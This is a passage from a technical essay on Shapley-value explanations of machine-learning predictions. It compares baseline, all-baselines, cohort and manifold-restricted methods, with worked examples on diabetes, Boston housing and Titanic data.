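The equal split also requires the same similarity rule for both copies. If every case counted as similar on x₁ but only exact matches counted as similar on x₂, x₂ would get all the credit.

### What each result depends on

The last table is an instance of a general property of cohort Shapley. The value function v(u) is the average prediction over the cohort, and who is in the cohort depends on the target, the recorded features and the similarity rule, not on the model. If two models f and g give the same prediction for every recorded case, they therefore have the same v(u) for every subset u, and so the same Shapley shares.

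In baseline Shapley, v(u) is the model's output at a hybrid of the target and the baseline, and no other case enters the calculation. Deleting half the patients, adding a thousand new ones or changing how BMI relates to blood pressure doesn't change the values, provided that nobody refits the model or moves the baseline. If the baseline is defined as the average patient, however, it moves when the data change.

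| What changes | Baseline Shapley, fixed baseline | All-baselines Shapley | Cohort Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, but no prediction on a recorded case | Can change | Can change | Cannot change |
| The recorded cases, but not the model or the target | Cannot change | Can change | Can change |

All-baselines Shapley has neither property, because it runs the model on hybrid points and averages over the data.

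Because of the first property, no refinement of cohort Shapley could make it give zero to the seven unused features. A list of patients and their predictions is not enough to determine which inputs the model uses, unless one also assumes something about the model's form, such as that it is linear. The same property allows the method to run without the model. Mase and colleagues point out that it can even run without predictions, by averaging the patients' recorded outcomes over each cohort instead. The resulting shares would describe how disease progression varies among similar patients.

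### A share that falls as its feature rises

For someone studying the model, credit for related features can also have the wrong sign. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is f = 100x + y and the data contain three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with predictions of 101, 100 and 1. The average prediction is 67.33. The targets (1, 1) and (1, 0) both have x = 1 and differ only in y.

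| Average prediction over the cohort | Target (1, 0) | Target (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 67.33 | 67.33 |
| Same x | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| Same y | 100 | 51 |
| Same x and y | 100 | 101 |

For the target (1, 0), the share of y is ½ × [(100 − 67.33) + (100 − 100.5)] = 16.08. For (1, 1), it is ½ × [(51 − 67.33) + (101 − 100.5)] = −7.92. Raising y from 0 to 1 raises the model's output by 1 and lowers the share of y by 24.

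This happens because knowing y changes the expected value of x. The only case with y = 0 has x = 1, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected value of x from 2/3 to 1, which adds 33.33 to the expected prediction because x has a coefficient of 100. The low y itself subtracts only 0.67. Learning that y = 1 lowers the expected value of x to 1/2, which subtracts 16.67, while the high y adds 0.33. In both cases, most of the credit given to y comes from the change in the expected value of x. Baseline Shapley with the mean as baseline gives y −0.67 for the first target and 0.33 for the second, a rise of 1, and gives x 33.33 both times.

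Sundararajan and Najmi warn that readers of the cohort values might think the model's output falls as y rises. But the coefficients in this example are extreme, and Sundararajan and Najmi report no significant failures of this kind in the diabetes data.

### When no two patients are alike

Continuous measurements cause a separate problem: when every value is unique, exact matching on any one feature leaves only the target in the cohort. The first feature added is then credited with the whole difference between the target's prediction and the average, and the other nine add nothing. Each of the ten features comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a tenth of the difference, regardless of how the model uses it.

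This doesn't happen in the original diabetes data because patients often share recorded values. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of random noise would give BMI and sex identical shares. The noise would barely change the predictions or the baseline values.

The remedy is a looser similarity rule. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting patients as similar if they differed by no more than 0.1 standard deviations on a feature, and then 0.2. The attributions changed with the setting, including those of s2, which the model does not use. They saw no principled way to choose between the settings. Mase and colleagues leave the choice to experts on the subject, and cite Andrew Gelman and David Park's related suggestion to break a continuous variable into as few as three levels.

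Both settings are narrow for a data set of this size. If a feature has a bell-shaped distribution, a window of 0.1 standard deviations on either side of its middle includes about 8 per cent of patients, or 26 of the roughly 330 that Sundararajan and Najmi used for training. If the features were unrelated, matching on a second would leave about two patients, and matching on a third would usually leave only the target. With the wider window, matching on one, two and three features would leave about 52, 8 and 1 patients. The real features are related, and sex has only two values, so the actual cohorts shrink more slowly. Even so, most of the credit in each order must go to the first few features, which makes the shares more equal.

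A very wide rule fails in the opposite way, as five invented cases show. Their values of (x₁, x₂) are (1, 2), (2, 5), (3, 1), (4, 4) and (5, 3). The model is f = x₁, so the average prediction is 3. The target is the last case, which has a prediction of 5. All-baselines Shapley gives x₁ a share of 2 and x₂ a share of 0.

| Largest difference that counts as similar | Cohort: x₁ | Cohort: x₂ | Cohort total |
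|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No width gives the all-baselines result. At width 0, the unused x₂ gets half the credit. At width 2, every case is similar to the target on x₂, so x₂ gets no credit, but the cohort for x₁ includes predictions of 3 and 4, and the shares account for only half of the difference of 2. At width 4, every cohort contains all five cases, so no input gets any credit.

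A related method does reach it. Aas, Jullum and Løland also average over cases near the target, giving closer ones more weight, but they put the target's known values into each case before running the model. If we replace their weights with the simple cut-offs from the last table, x₁ and x₂ get shares of 1 and 1 at width 0, 1.83 and 0.17 at width 1, and 2 and 0 at larger widths. The total stays at 2 throughout. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, note that this approach is the same as assuming independent features once every case counts as similar. The drawback is that the model again runs on hybrid points, though at narrow widths these are close to real cases.

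### Estimating the averages instead of counting cases

Cohort Shapley takes its averages directly from the recorded cases. Many other methods treat those cases as a sample and estimate the average prediction among all the people who might share the target's known values. Olsen and colleagues divide these methods into two groups. One group learns how the features vary together, draws plausible values for the unknown ones and runs the model on the results. The other trains regressions to predict the model's output from only the known features, using either one regression per subset of features or a single one for all subsets. These regressions are trained on the model's predictions for recorded cases, so, like cohort Shapley, they don't require running the model on hybrid points.

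Ten features have 1,022 subsets besides the empty and full sets, and fitting a separate deep learning regression for each was too slow to be practical. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a table of examples and predicts new rows in one pass without retraining, so the same network works for every subset.

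Nobody knows the true conditional averages for real data, so Olsen and Christensen use a score that Frye and colleagues proposed in 2021. The score is the squared difference between the full prediction and the estimated average for a subset, averaged over all test cases and subsets. A lower score is better, but even perfect estimates would score above zero, because the unknown features usually affect the prediction.

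| Data | Average correlation of features | Score if features treated as independent | Best TabPFN score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.169 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

The diabetes data again cover 442 patients, but the linear model is different. An ordinary linear regression for each subset scored 0.126 in 1.9 seconds, while the best TabPFN versions scored 0.125 in more than 12 minutes on a graphics processor. For the wine data, where the model is a random forest, separate random forests did much better than TabPFN but took over nine hours, while TabPFN took about half an hour. In both cases, the best simple advice is Olsen and colleagues' recommendation to estimate the averages with a regression of the same form as the model.

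In simulated data with a bell-shaped distribution, methods that assumed such a distribution were the most accurate. Their accuracy fell notably when Olsen and Christensen switched to a different distribution. TabPFN was the best regression method there, but it did worse when the model being explained was a random forest.

All-baselines Shapley treats features as independent. A poor score for this approach shows only that it estimates conditional averages badly, and it can still describe the model exactly.

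Better estimates would fix the problem of tiny cohorts, but they would still not give unused features an importance of zero. In Janzing and colleagues' example with the copied feature, the distribution is known exactly, and x₂ still gets 1/4. Mase and colleagues also object that such methods need a second black box to explain the first, whereas anyone can list the members of a cohort and check the average.

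### A failure of linearity that comes from changing the list of features

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that the conditional method breaks linearity, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of their attributions. This would be awkward for a random forest, whose prediction is the average of many trees. Their example has one rare case at (5, 5), which is the target, and two common ones at (1, 1) and (1, 2), each with a probability of almost a half. The first model is f₁ = y² and the second is f₂ = x. The figures below ignore the tiny weight of the rare case in the averages.

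For f₁, they treat y as the only feature, so it gets the whole difference between 25 and the average of 2.5, or 22.5. For f₂, they treat x as the only feature, so y gets nothing. For f₁ + f₂, they use both features. The target's value is unique on both, so each feature gets half the difference between 30 and the average of 3.5, or 13.25. But linearity seems to require a share of 22.5 for y.

But the three calculations divide credit among different sets of players. If both features are on the list every time, the numbers add up.

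| Model | Share of x | Share of y |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ = y² | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| f₂ = x | 2 | 2 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 13.25 | 13.25 |

This must happen for any two models. The cohort does not depend on the model, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the value function of f₁ + f₂ is the sum of the value functions of f₁ and f₂. The Shapley formula is additive, so each feature's Shapley value for f₁ + f₂ is also the sum of its Shapley values for f₁ and f₂.

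The example does show that adding an unused feature to the list can change the shares of the others. Once x is on the list for f₁, the share of y drops from 22.5 to 11.25. This is the same failure of the dummy axiom, and it matters in practice because someone has to decide which columns to include. In the copied-feature example, x₁ gets 1/2 if it is the only feature listed, 1/4 with one copy and 1/6 with two. If a hospital recorded weight in both kilograms and pounds, each column would get half the importance that weight would get if recorded once. Baseline Shapley gives an extra unused column zero and does not change the other shares.

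Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data, for an ensemble of two shallow trees. A tree with two levels of splits can use at most three features. If they explained each tree using only its own features, as in the worked example, these failures may have the same cause. Listing all ten features for every tree would remove that cause.

### Why only baseline Shapley satisfies the axioms about the model

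The uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley avoids these complications because its axioms concern f itself. The example of 100x + y broke one of these axioms, demand monotonicity, under which a feature that never lowers the output must not lose credit as its value rises. The theorem's technical conditions include limits on how steep the model can be.

The proof turns model explanation into the older economics problem of how to share the cost of a joint service among users with different demands. It has four steps.

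1. Shift each feature so that the baseline is zero, and reverse its sign if necessary so that the target's value is not negative. Indifference to units guarantees that this leaves the attributions unchanged.
2. Add to the model a linear function steep enough that the total never falls as any feature rises. The original model is then this total minus the linear function.
3. Both functions now behave like costs, which are never lower when demand is higher. Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin had shown in 1999 that only one way of sharing such costs, the Shapley–Shubik method, satisfies the axioms.
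4. By linearity, the attributions for the original model must be the difference between the two sets of cost shares, and this difference equals baseline Shapley.

Without demand monotonicity, methods other than baseline Shapley also satisfy the axioms. One is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope with respect to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the target. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³, the output rises by 216 from a baseline of (0, 0) to a target of (5, 1). Baseline Shapley divides this rise into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, which are in proportion to the input values 5 and 1. Replacing demand monotonicity with an axiom that requires such proportions makes integrated gradients the unique method.

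Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on the same two points using a model that outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to x₂. For baseline Shapley, they mistakenly report 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. Raising either feature alone leaves the minimum unchanged, and then raising the other increases it by 1, so each feature should get 1/2. A value of −1.5 for x₂ would violate demand monotonicity, because raising x₂ never lowers the minimum.

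Averaging over many baselines keeps most of these properties but can lose symmetry. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and the target is (2, 2). In the data, each feature is either 1 or 2, and x₁ is 2 in 90 per cent of cases while x₂ is 2 in 10 per cent. All-baselines Shapley attributes 0.1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂, although the two are interchangeable in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi list this as a failure. Janzing and colleagues disagree, because the target's x₂ is much further from its average than its x₁ is, and so accounts for more of the target's unusual prediction. Their argument is persuasive if the aim is to explain why a case differs from the average.

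### Changing the input and changing the patient

Janzing and colleagues also argue for the interventional method without relying on axioms. They start from a distinction that Judea Pearl formalised in the study of causes, between observing a variable's value and setting it. In the courier example, this is the difference between learning a parcel's size and changing it.

They then separate a patient's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The true features may influence one another in ways nobody fully understands. The model's inputs cause its output, which is the only causal fact they need. To find the effect of some inputs, they set those inputs to the target's values and let the rest vary together as they naturally do, without adjusting them for the values just set. The average output is then exactly the value all-baselines Shapley uses.

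The theory in the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP called for conditional averages, and the software approximated them with interventional ones. On this view, the interventional averages are correct and the theory was mistaken. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others, including Aas, Jullum and Løland, from "improving" the approximation.

Their experiments add less than their argument. They compared the two approaches on linear models, with simulated data and with smartphone measurements of human activity, and found that the interventional values were closer to the true attributions. But they defined the true attribution as each coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear model, that is the all-baselines value, so the interventional values were bound to match it, apart from sampling error.

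The causal argument settles what happens when someone edits an input. A patient can't use it to work out what would happen if she lost weight, since her blood pressure and serum measurements would probably change too. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attributions with real causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. She can't use cohort Shapley for this either, because people with a lower BMI may differ from her in many other ways.

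The reply to Janzing and colleagues is that some questions concern the data as well as the model. A doctor may want to know which of a patient's measurements indicate that her predicted score will be high, and age can do so even if the formula leaves it out. Someone checking for indirect discrimination may care about a characteristic, such as race, that the model never received. Mase and colleagues conclude that baseline and cohort Shapley "address different problems", and the diabetes case supports them. A nonzero share for s2 is misleading to an engineer who asks whether the model uses it, since its coefficient is zero, but a zero share would hide from the doctor that s2 can help to anticipate the model's prediction.

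Even for the engineer, a zero share does not prove that the model ignores a feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional method guarantees an unused feature a share of zero. Even under that method, a feature the model uses can also get zero. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the target, each feature adds 1 when it changes first and subtracts 1 when it changes second, so both get zero although the model depends on both. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that contributions can cancel to give a Shapley value of zero, and that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function. Showing that a model ignores s2 requires looking at the coefficient of s2, or varying s2 across many different patients and checking that the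 output never changes.

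## One Boston neighbourhood: importance that comes from points no one has observed

The diabetes model was linear, so at an odd hybrid point it followed the same straight-line rule as everywhere else. A more flexible model can behave erratically where it had no data to learn from. Mase and colleagues give an example from the Boston housing data, which Harrison and Rubinfeld published in 1978. The data describe 506 areas in and around Boston by 13 features, and the quantity to predict is the median house value in thousands of dollars. Four of the features matter here:

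- CRIM, the crime rate per head
- RM, the average number of rooms
- ZN, the proportion of residential land zoned for lots over 25,000 square feet
- LSTAT, the percentage of residents whom the data set's authors classed as "lower status"

The data set was a standard teaching example for decades. It has fallen out of use largely because another feature, a transformed share of Black residents, is built on the assumption that segregation can raise house prices. Scikit-learn's maintainers removed the data set from the library in 2022.

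Mase and colleagues predicted house values with XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees, and then explained the prediction for area 205, the only one with an average of 8.034 rooms. They chose it because some of its hybrid points lie far from any recorded area. They say that many other areas have the same property, and they did not search for the most extreme case. Their baseline sets every feature to its mean.

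### How crime came first

The model predicts 28.38 for the target and 13.43 for the baseline, so baseline Shapley divides a difference of 14.95 among the features. Crime gets the largest share, rooms and LSTAT also get large shares, and the other ten features get little. Under cohort Shapley, rooms, zoning and LSTAT rank highest, and crime is among the least important.

Mase and colleagues trace crime's ranking as the most important feature to a hybrid point that combines the target's many rooms with the average crime rate. The training data contained nothing like this point. The model predicts 14.17 there, which is only 0.74 above its prediction for the baseline but 14.21 below its prediction for the target. Large houses therefore seem to add almost nothing to the prediction until crime also falls to the target's level, so crime gets the credit for the increase.

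A two-feature example shows how much can depend on such a point. Suppose the target and the baseline differ only in crime and rooms, and the model predicts 18 (an invented figure) for low crime with average rooms. Crime then adds 4.57 if it changes first. If it changes second, the amount it adds depends on the prediction for many rooms with average crime.

| Prediction for many rooms and average crime | Share of crime | Share of rooms |
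|---|---|---|
| 14.17 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 11.0 |

The predictions for real areas could be the same in all three rows, yet crime goes from a clear first to a distant second.

The real calculation has 13 features and up to 8,190 hybrid points, so a single point has much less weight. Suppose the point at 14.17 differs from the target only in its crime rate. Crime then gains 14.21 in the one in 13 orders where it changes last, which adds about 1.1 to its share. For crime to rank first, there must be similar jumps at many other points. Mase and colleagues present their explanation as a belief, but they have some further evidence for it. When they split the baseline attribution for area 205 into parts from realistic and unrealistic inputs, a substantial proportion came from the unrealistic ones. Baseline Shapley also ranks crime highly across all 506 areas, giving most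 of the importance to LSTAT, rooms, crime and air pollution, while cohort Shapley spreads it over more features.

Decision trees are prone to this because their splits divide up the whole space of possible inputs, including parts with no data. A tree may learn from areas with ordinary houses that a certain crime rate predicts a low price. It then applies the same split to an area of mansions with that crime rate, even though the data contain no such area from which it could have learned otherwise.

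Owen plots crime against large-lot zoning to show that part of this space is empty. Either feature can be large, but no area has large values of both. When he shuffles one column against the other, the new points spread into the empty part of the plot. He writes that these random pairings "do not describe 1970s Boston".

### Why cohort Shapley gives crime so little

For the cohorts, an area counts as similar to the target on a feature if their values differ by less than a tenth of the gap between the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. Matching on crime removes far fewer areas than matching on rooms. This limits how much matching on crime can raise a cohort's average, because the rise equals the fraction of areas removed times the gap between the averages of the kept and removed areas. If that gap is 10, removing 20 per cent of the areas raises the average by 2, and removing 90 per cent raises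 it by 9.

The low rank of crime therefore depends partly on the similarity rule. A narrower rule for crime would remove more areas and might give crime a larger share. Few areas have houses as large as the target's, so the high rank of rooms also has a weakness, which is that it is based on averages over small cohorts.

### Credit for zoning

Zoning shows the reverse pattern. The model makes little or no use of it, and baseline Shapley gives it zero importance, but cohort Shapley ranks it among the top three features because it is related to LSTAT. Areas with little large-lot zoning can have almost any LSTAT, but areas with more of it don't have the highest LSTAT values. Learning that the target has a lot of large-lot zoning therefore rules out many areas with high LSTAT and low predicted prices, which raises the average prediction.

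Six invented areas illustrate this. Four have low zoning, with LSTAT values of 4, 12, 20 and 28, and two have high zoning, with values of 4 and 8. The model is 30 − LSTAT and ignores zoning. The average prediction is 17.33, and the two areas with an LSTAT of 4 each have a prediction of 26. With exact matching for the cohorts and the mean as the baseline, the shares are:

| Target, with LSTAT = 4 | Baseline: LSTAT | Baseline: zoning | Cohort: LSTAT | Cohort: zoning |
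|---|---|---|---|---|
| High zoning | 8.67 | 0 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| Low zoning | 8.67 | 0 | 10.33 | −1.67 |

The model gives both areas the same prediction for the same reason, and baseline Shapley explains them identically. Cohort Shapley gives zoning a positive share in the area where it is high, because that makes a high price more likely, and a negative share in the area where it is low, because that makes a high price less likely.

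### Two totals for one house price

The two methods also divide different totals to rank the features of area 205. Baseline Shapley divides 14.95, the difference between the model's prediction for the area and its output at the average point, 13.43. Cohort Shapley measures from the model's average prediction for the 506 areas, so even if area 205 is alone in its final cohort, the totals match only if that average is also 13.43.

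Mase and colleagues do not state the average prediction. We can't use the average recorded price instead, because a model's predictions can be too high or too low overall. If the predictions averaged 18, for example, cohort Shapley would divide only 10.38 among the features. The remaining 4.57 of the baseline total would be the gap between the prediction at the average point and the average prediction, which has nothing to do with area 205. We can still compare how the two methods rank the features, but not the sizes of the shares they assign.

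### How many artificial points look real

Mase and colleagues measured how common unrealistic inputs are. They call a point *realistic* if at least one recorded case is similar to it on every feature. They made artificial points by drawing each feature's value separately from its own column. For comparison, they set aside 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the real cases and checked those against the rest. They averaged the results over 100 runs. The table gives the rates at a similarity threshold of 0.2.

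| Data | Real cases held out | Artificial points |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 90–96% realistic | 86% realistic |
| Boston areas | Over 90% realistic | About 13% realistic |

Up to a tenth of the real held-out cases fail the test, so failing it does not prove that a point is unrealistic. On the Titanic data, the artificial points fail only slightly more often than actual passengers. On the Boston data, about 87 per cent of the artificial points fail.

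The share of points that pass also depends on the threshold, which can be set wide enough to pass every point or narrow enough to fail even real cases, so a rate is informative only when compared with the rate for held-out cases at the same threshold. Mase and colleagues attribute the low Boston figure partly to the larger number of features, since a point must resemble one recorded area on all 13 at once. But held-out areas face the same requirement and usually pass. If the features were independent, artificial points and held-out areas would pass about equally often, so the gap arises because drawing each feature's value separately breaks the relationships between features.

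The 13 per cent figure does not apply directly to baseline Shapley, which does not draw each feature separately. More of baseline Shapley's hybrid points are likely to be realistic when the baseline is a real area rather than an average.

### Should the model's output there count?

The model does output 14.17 at that point. If a town built large houses in a district with average crime, and the other features also matched, the model would value them at 14.17, but buyers might value them differently. An engineer who plans to use the model on new areas would want to know about this behaviour before encountering a real case.

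Mase and colleagues set out to explain predictions whether or not they are sound, partly because an explanation can show that a model is unsound, so objecting that the prediction is unreliable is not enough. Their stronger objection is about relevance, because the shares can depend on outputs that no real case receives, as they did for f₂ in the eight-row table. An explanation that depends on the model's behaviour at hybrid points can mislead a reader who takes it as an account of how the model treats real cases.

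Mase and colleagues also describe an extreme version of the problem, from earlier work by Owen and Clémentine Prieur. Two yes-or-no features can take the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but never (1, 1). For a case at (0, 1), changing the first feature alone would produce (1, 1), so they argue that this change should not count towards the first feature's importance. Crime and large-lot zoning come close to this pattern, but an area with a lot of both is improbable rather than impossible.

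That difference shows a limit of cohort Shapley. Large houses in an area with average crime are possible even if the data contain no close match, but cohort Shapley uses only recorded cases, so it leaves them out. Mase and colleagues concede that such cases could be useful, but exclude them because they find it "exceedingly difficult" to tell from a sample which unrecorded cases are possible. Their rule also relies on clean data, since an impossible case recorded through a typing error counts as real.

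One compromise is to treat a large baseline share as a reason to look further. Mase and colleagues suggest something similar for the measure Leo Breiman introduced with random forests, which shuffles one feature's column and records how much accuracy falls. They call it a "one way diagnostic" because a small fall is good evidence that the feature matters little, while a large fall may mean only that the model extrapolates badly. For area 205, one could list the hybrid points where changing crime has the largest effect and check whether any recorded area is near them.

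### Keeping hybrid points within a plausible region

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) presents ManifoldShap, which adds a filter to the interventional calculation to discard implausible hybrid points and keep the rest. The version closest to all-baselines Shapley works as follows.

1. The user chooses a region of plausible inputs. It can be everywhere that the density of the data exceeds a cut-off, or the smallest region that holds a set share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent. It can also come from a classifier that has learned to tell real cases from altered ones.
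2. For each subset u of the features, the method builds the same hybrid points as all-baselines Shapley.
3. It discards the resulting points that fall outside the region and averages the model's output over the rest. This average is v(u).
4. The Shapley formula divides the total as usual.

The six invented areas show the effect of the region's size. In this example, the target has high zoning and an LSTAT of 4, and the region excludes areas that combine high zoning with an LSTAT above some limit.

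| Highest LSTAT allowed with high zoning | Share of LSTAT | Share of zoning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8.67 | 0 |
| 25 | 7.13 | 1.53 |
| 15 | 5.83 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 3.67 |

Without a limit, the method gives the all-baselines result. As the region shrinks, zoning gains credit although the model never uses it, and at the tightest limit it gets slightly more than the 3.33 it had under cohort Shapley. Zoning gains this credit because setting it to high now removes the points with high LSTAT, so the relationship between the features affects the shares. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region gives more protection from the model's behaviour at strange inputs but makes the shares a less accurate description of the effect of changing each input.

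If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in the region, then v(u) differs by at most δ for every subset u. Each share is an average of differences between two such values, so it can change by at most 2δ. Changes to the model outside the region do not affect the shares.

In their first experiment, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returns the first feature. They then added five times the second feature to the model's output, but only outside an estimated region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. The original and altered models are indistinguishable on test data. Across 500 cases, they counted how often each method ranked the second feature above the first.

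| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | Over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

The conditional method ranked the unused second feature first in over 30 per cent of cases even for the original model, because of the correlation.

They also tested the method on two real data sets, one about criminal defendants and one about crime in US communities. Their model used only race, or a community's racial make-up, within the plausible region and only two invented columns outside it. The interventional and conditional methods ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first.

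These results favour ManifoldShap more than a neutral test would. Taufiq and colleagues deliberately made the invented columns correlate with race, which was bound to mislead the conditional method, and they measured errors against the interventional values of the unaltered model. On the real data, they altered the model outside the region they gave to ManifoldShap. Someone trying to hide a biased model would not limit the changes this way, and ManifoldShap would offer less protection if its region included some of the altered points.

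The main practical difficulty is finding the region of plausible inputs. Sarpong and Commey regard restricting inputs to this region as the principled remedy, but they note that it requires an additional model that someone must also validate. Mase and colleagues doubt that any reliable method can determine exactly where a distribution ends.

In 2022, Yeh and colleagues proposed an alternative that avoids a sharp boundary by multiplying the model's output at each hybrid point by the density of the data there. Improbable points then have little influence, but Taufiq and colleagues show that the result no longer explains the model. Their example is f = exp(x₁²/2), with two independent features that each follow a standard normal distribution. The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output. The product depends only on x₂, so x₁ gets zero importance although it is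 the only feature the model uses.

*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) shows the effects of extrapolation on a simple model made of straight-line segments. It also proposes a method that averages over the data, as all-baselines Shapley does, but doesn't make the model extrapolate.

TreeSHAP is another way to measure importance for tree models such as the one in the Boston example. In each tree, it finds the leaves, or end points, that are compatible with the target's known features and averages the predictions for the recorded cases in them. According to Mase and colleagues, it uses only observed data and cannot give credit to a feature the model ignores, so it would avoid both the hybrid point at 14.17 and any credit for an unused zoning feature. They object that which cases count as similar then depends on the trees, which were fitted to the outcomes, and differs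 from tree to tree. In a dispute over whether a model treated someone unfairly, they would want to know who was in the comparison group.

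## The Titanic passengers: one baseline, every passenger as baseline, or a cohort

The Boston model behaved oddly at inputs far from its data. Mase and colleagues also compared the methods on a smoother model, a logistic regression that predicts whether a Titanic passenger survived. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability, so its output has no sudden jumps. The data cover 1,045 passengers with complete records. The six features are ticket class, sex, age, fare, the number of siblings and spouses aboard, and the number of parents and children aboard.

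They explained every passenger's prediction with three different references:

- the average passenger, who has a fractional sex and a fractional ticket class
- every passenger in turn, which is all-baselines Shapley
- cohorts that match the target exactly on class, sex and the two family counts, and to within a tenth of the feature's range on age and fare

### Fare gains credit and sex loses it

Using a single baseline gave nearly the same shares as using every passenger as a baseline. Cohort Shapley differed from both, mainly for passengers with very high or very low predictions. For these passengers, it gave sex a smaller share than baseline Shapley did, and it gave fare a substantial share, which baseline Shapley did not.

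Mase and colleagues don't explain this result, but fare probably gains credit as zoning did in Boston, because it is related to other features. Expensive tickets, for example, were mostly first class. An example with ten invented passengers and only two features shows the effect. The model starts from log odds of −2, adds 3 for a woman and 1 for a high fare, and converts the total into a probability.

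| Passengers | Number | Predicted chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Women, high fare | 3 | 0.881 |
| Women, low fare | 1 | 0.731 |
| Men, high fare | 1 | 0.269 |
| Men, low fare | 5 | 0.119 |

The average prediction is 0.424. The shares for the passengers with the highest and lowest predictions are:

| Reference | Woman, high fare: sex | Woman, high fare: fare | Man, low fare: sex | Man, low fare: fare |
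|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average passenger | 0.366 | 0.114 | −0.212 | −0.070 |
| Every passenger | 0.367 | 0.090 | −0.245 | −0.060 |
| Cohorts | 0.286 | 0.171 | −0.191 | −0.114 |

This is the same pattern as in the real data. Three of the four passengers with high fares are women, so narrowing the cohort to high fares also raises the proportion of women from 40 to 75 per cent. Cohort Shapley therefore attributes part of the effect of sex to fare. For the one woman with a low fare, whose sex and fare have opposite effects, cohort Shapley instead gives sex a larger share than all-baselines Shapley, 0.465 against 0.367.

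### More baselines do not make a cohort

All-baselines Shapley and cohort Shapley both average over the whole passenger list, and both divide the difference between the target's prediction and the average prediction among the features. But using more baselines does not turn one method into the other. Herren and Hahn show in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) that all-baselines Shapley is still an average of single-baseline calculations, each of which swaps feature values between two passengers.

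For the woman with a high fare, all-baselines Shapley finds the value of knowing her fare by giving all ten passengers a high fare. Six of the ten are men, and the average prediction is 0.514. Cohort Shapley keeps only the four passengers who actually paid a high fare. One of them is a man, and their average prediction is 0.728. Ten thousand passengers in the same proportions would give the same two averages. The averages would be equal only if fare and sex were unrelated.

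Mase and colleagues split the feature shares for the first passenger in the data into parts from realistic and unrealistic inputs. With the average passenger as the baseline, a substantial part came from unrealistic inputs, since the average passenger has a fractional sex and no real passenger does. With every passenger as a baseline, that part was much smaller, and reassigning it to other features would not have changed the top two, sex and class.

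The two kinds of baseline still gave nearly the same shares, which suggests that unrealistic inputs explain little of the gap between baseline and cohort Shapley here, unlike in the Boston data. Mixed passengers mostly resemble real ones in the Titanic data, and a logistic regression gives a half-female passenger a prediction between a man's and a woman's. The gap more likely comes from the relationships between features.

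Using the average passenger as the baseline still changes the total. In the invented data, the model predicts 0.401 for a passenger with the average sex and fare, while the average prediction is 0.424. Mase and colleagues found a similar gap in the real data. They would have found no gap if they had explained the log odds instead of the probability, because a logistic regression is linear in the log odds.

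Cohort Shapley was also the fastest method, because it only averages predictions that already exist. On a desktop computer, explaining all 1,045 passengers took 6 seconds with cohorts, 22 seconds with the average passenger as the baseline and 33 seconds with every passenger as a baseline. For the 506 Boston areas, which have 13 features, the same methods took 24 minutes, 2.6 hours and 5.8 hours.

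### From one passenger to all of them

Mase and colleagues plotted the cohort shares of all the passengers, ordered by predicted survival. The plot shows groups of passengers with similar explanations. Between roughly the 400th and 600th passengers, for example, sex has a negative share and class has a positive one. Many of these passengers are men who were not in the lowest class.

Averaging all the passengers' shares for sex does not measure how much sex matters across the whole ship, because positive and negative shares cancel.

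In all-baselines Shapley, each feature's shares average exactly zero across all passengers because the method compares every pair in both directions. It compares passenger A with passenger B when A is the target, and B with A when B is the target. Both comparisons use the same hybrid points in opposite directions, so a feature that gets 0.2 in one gets −0.2 in the other.

With exact matching, cohort Shapley values average to zero for a different reason. In the invented data, the average prediction is 0.843 for the four women and 0.144 for the six men, and the value of knowing a passenger's sex is the average for their group. Averaging these values over all ten passengers gives the overall average prediction, 0.424. The same happens for every subset of features, so on average no feature adds anything. A distance rule like the one for age and fare creates overlapping cohorts instead of separate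 groups, so the average may not be exactly zero.

Mase and colleagues write that baseline Shapley values also average to zero, but with a single baseline this happens only if the baseline's prediction equals the average prediction. In the invented data, when the average passenger is the baseline, the shares average about 0.019 for sex and 0.003 for fare.

### Squared values

To stop the cancellation, Mase and colleagues square the differences before applying the Shapley formula. For cohort Shapley, the squared value function is

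v(u) = (average prediction over the cohort − average prediction over everyone)²

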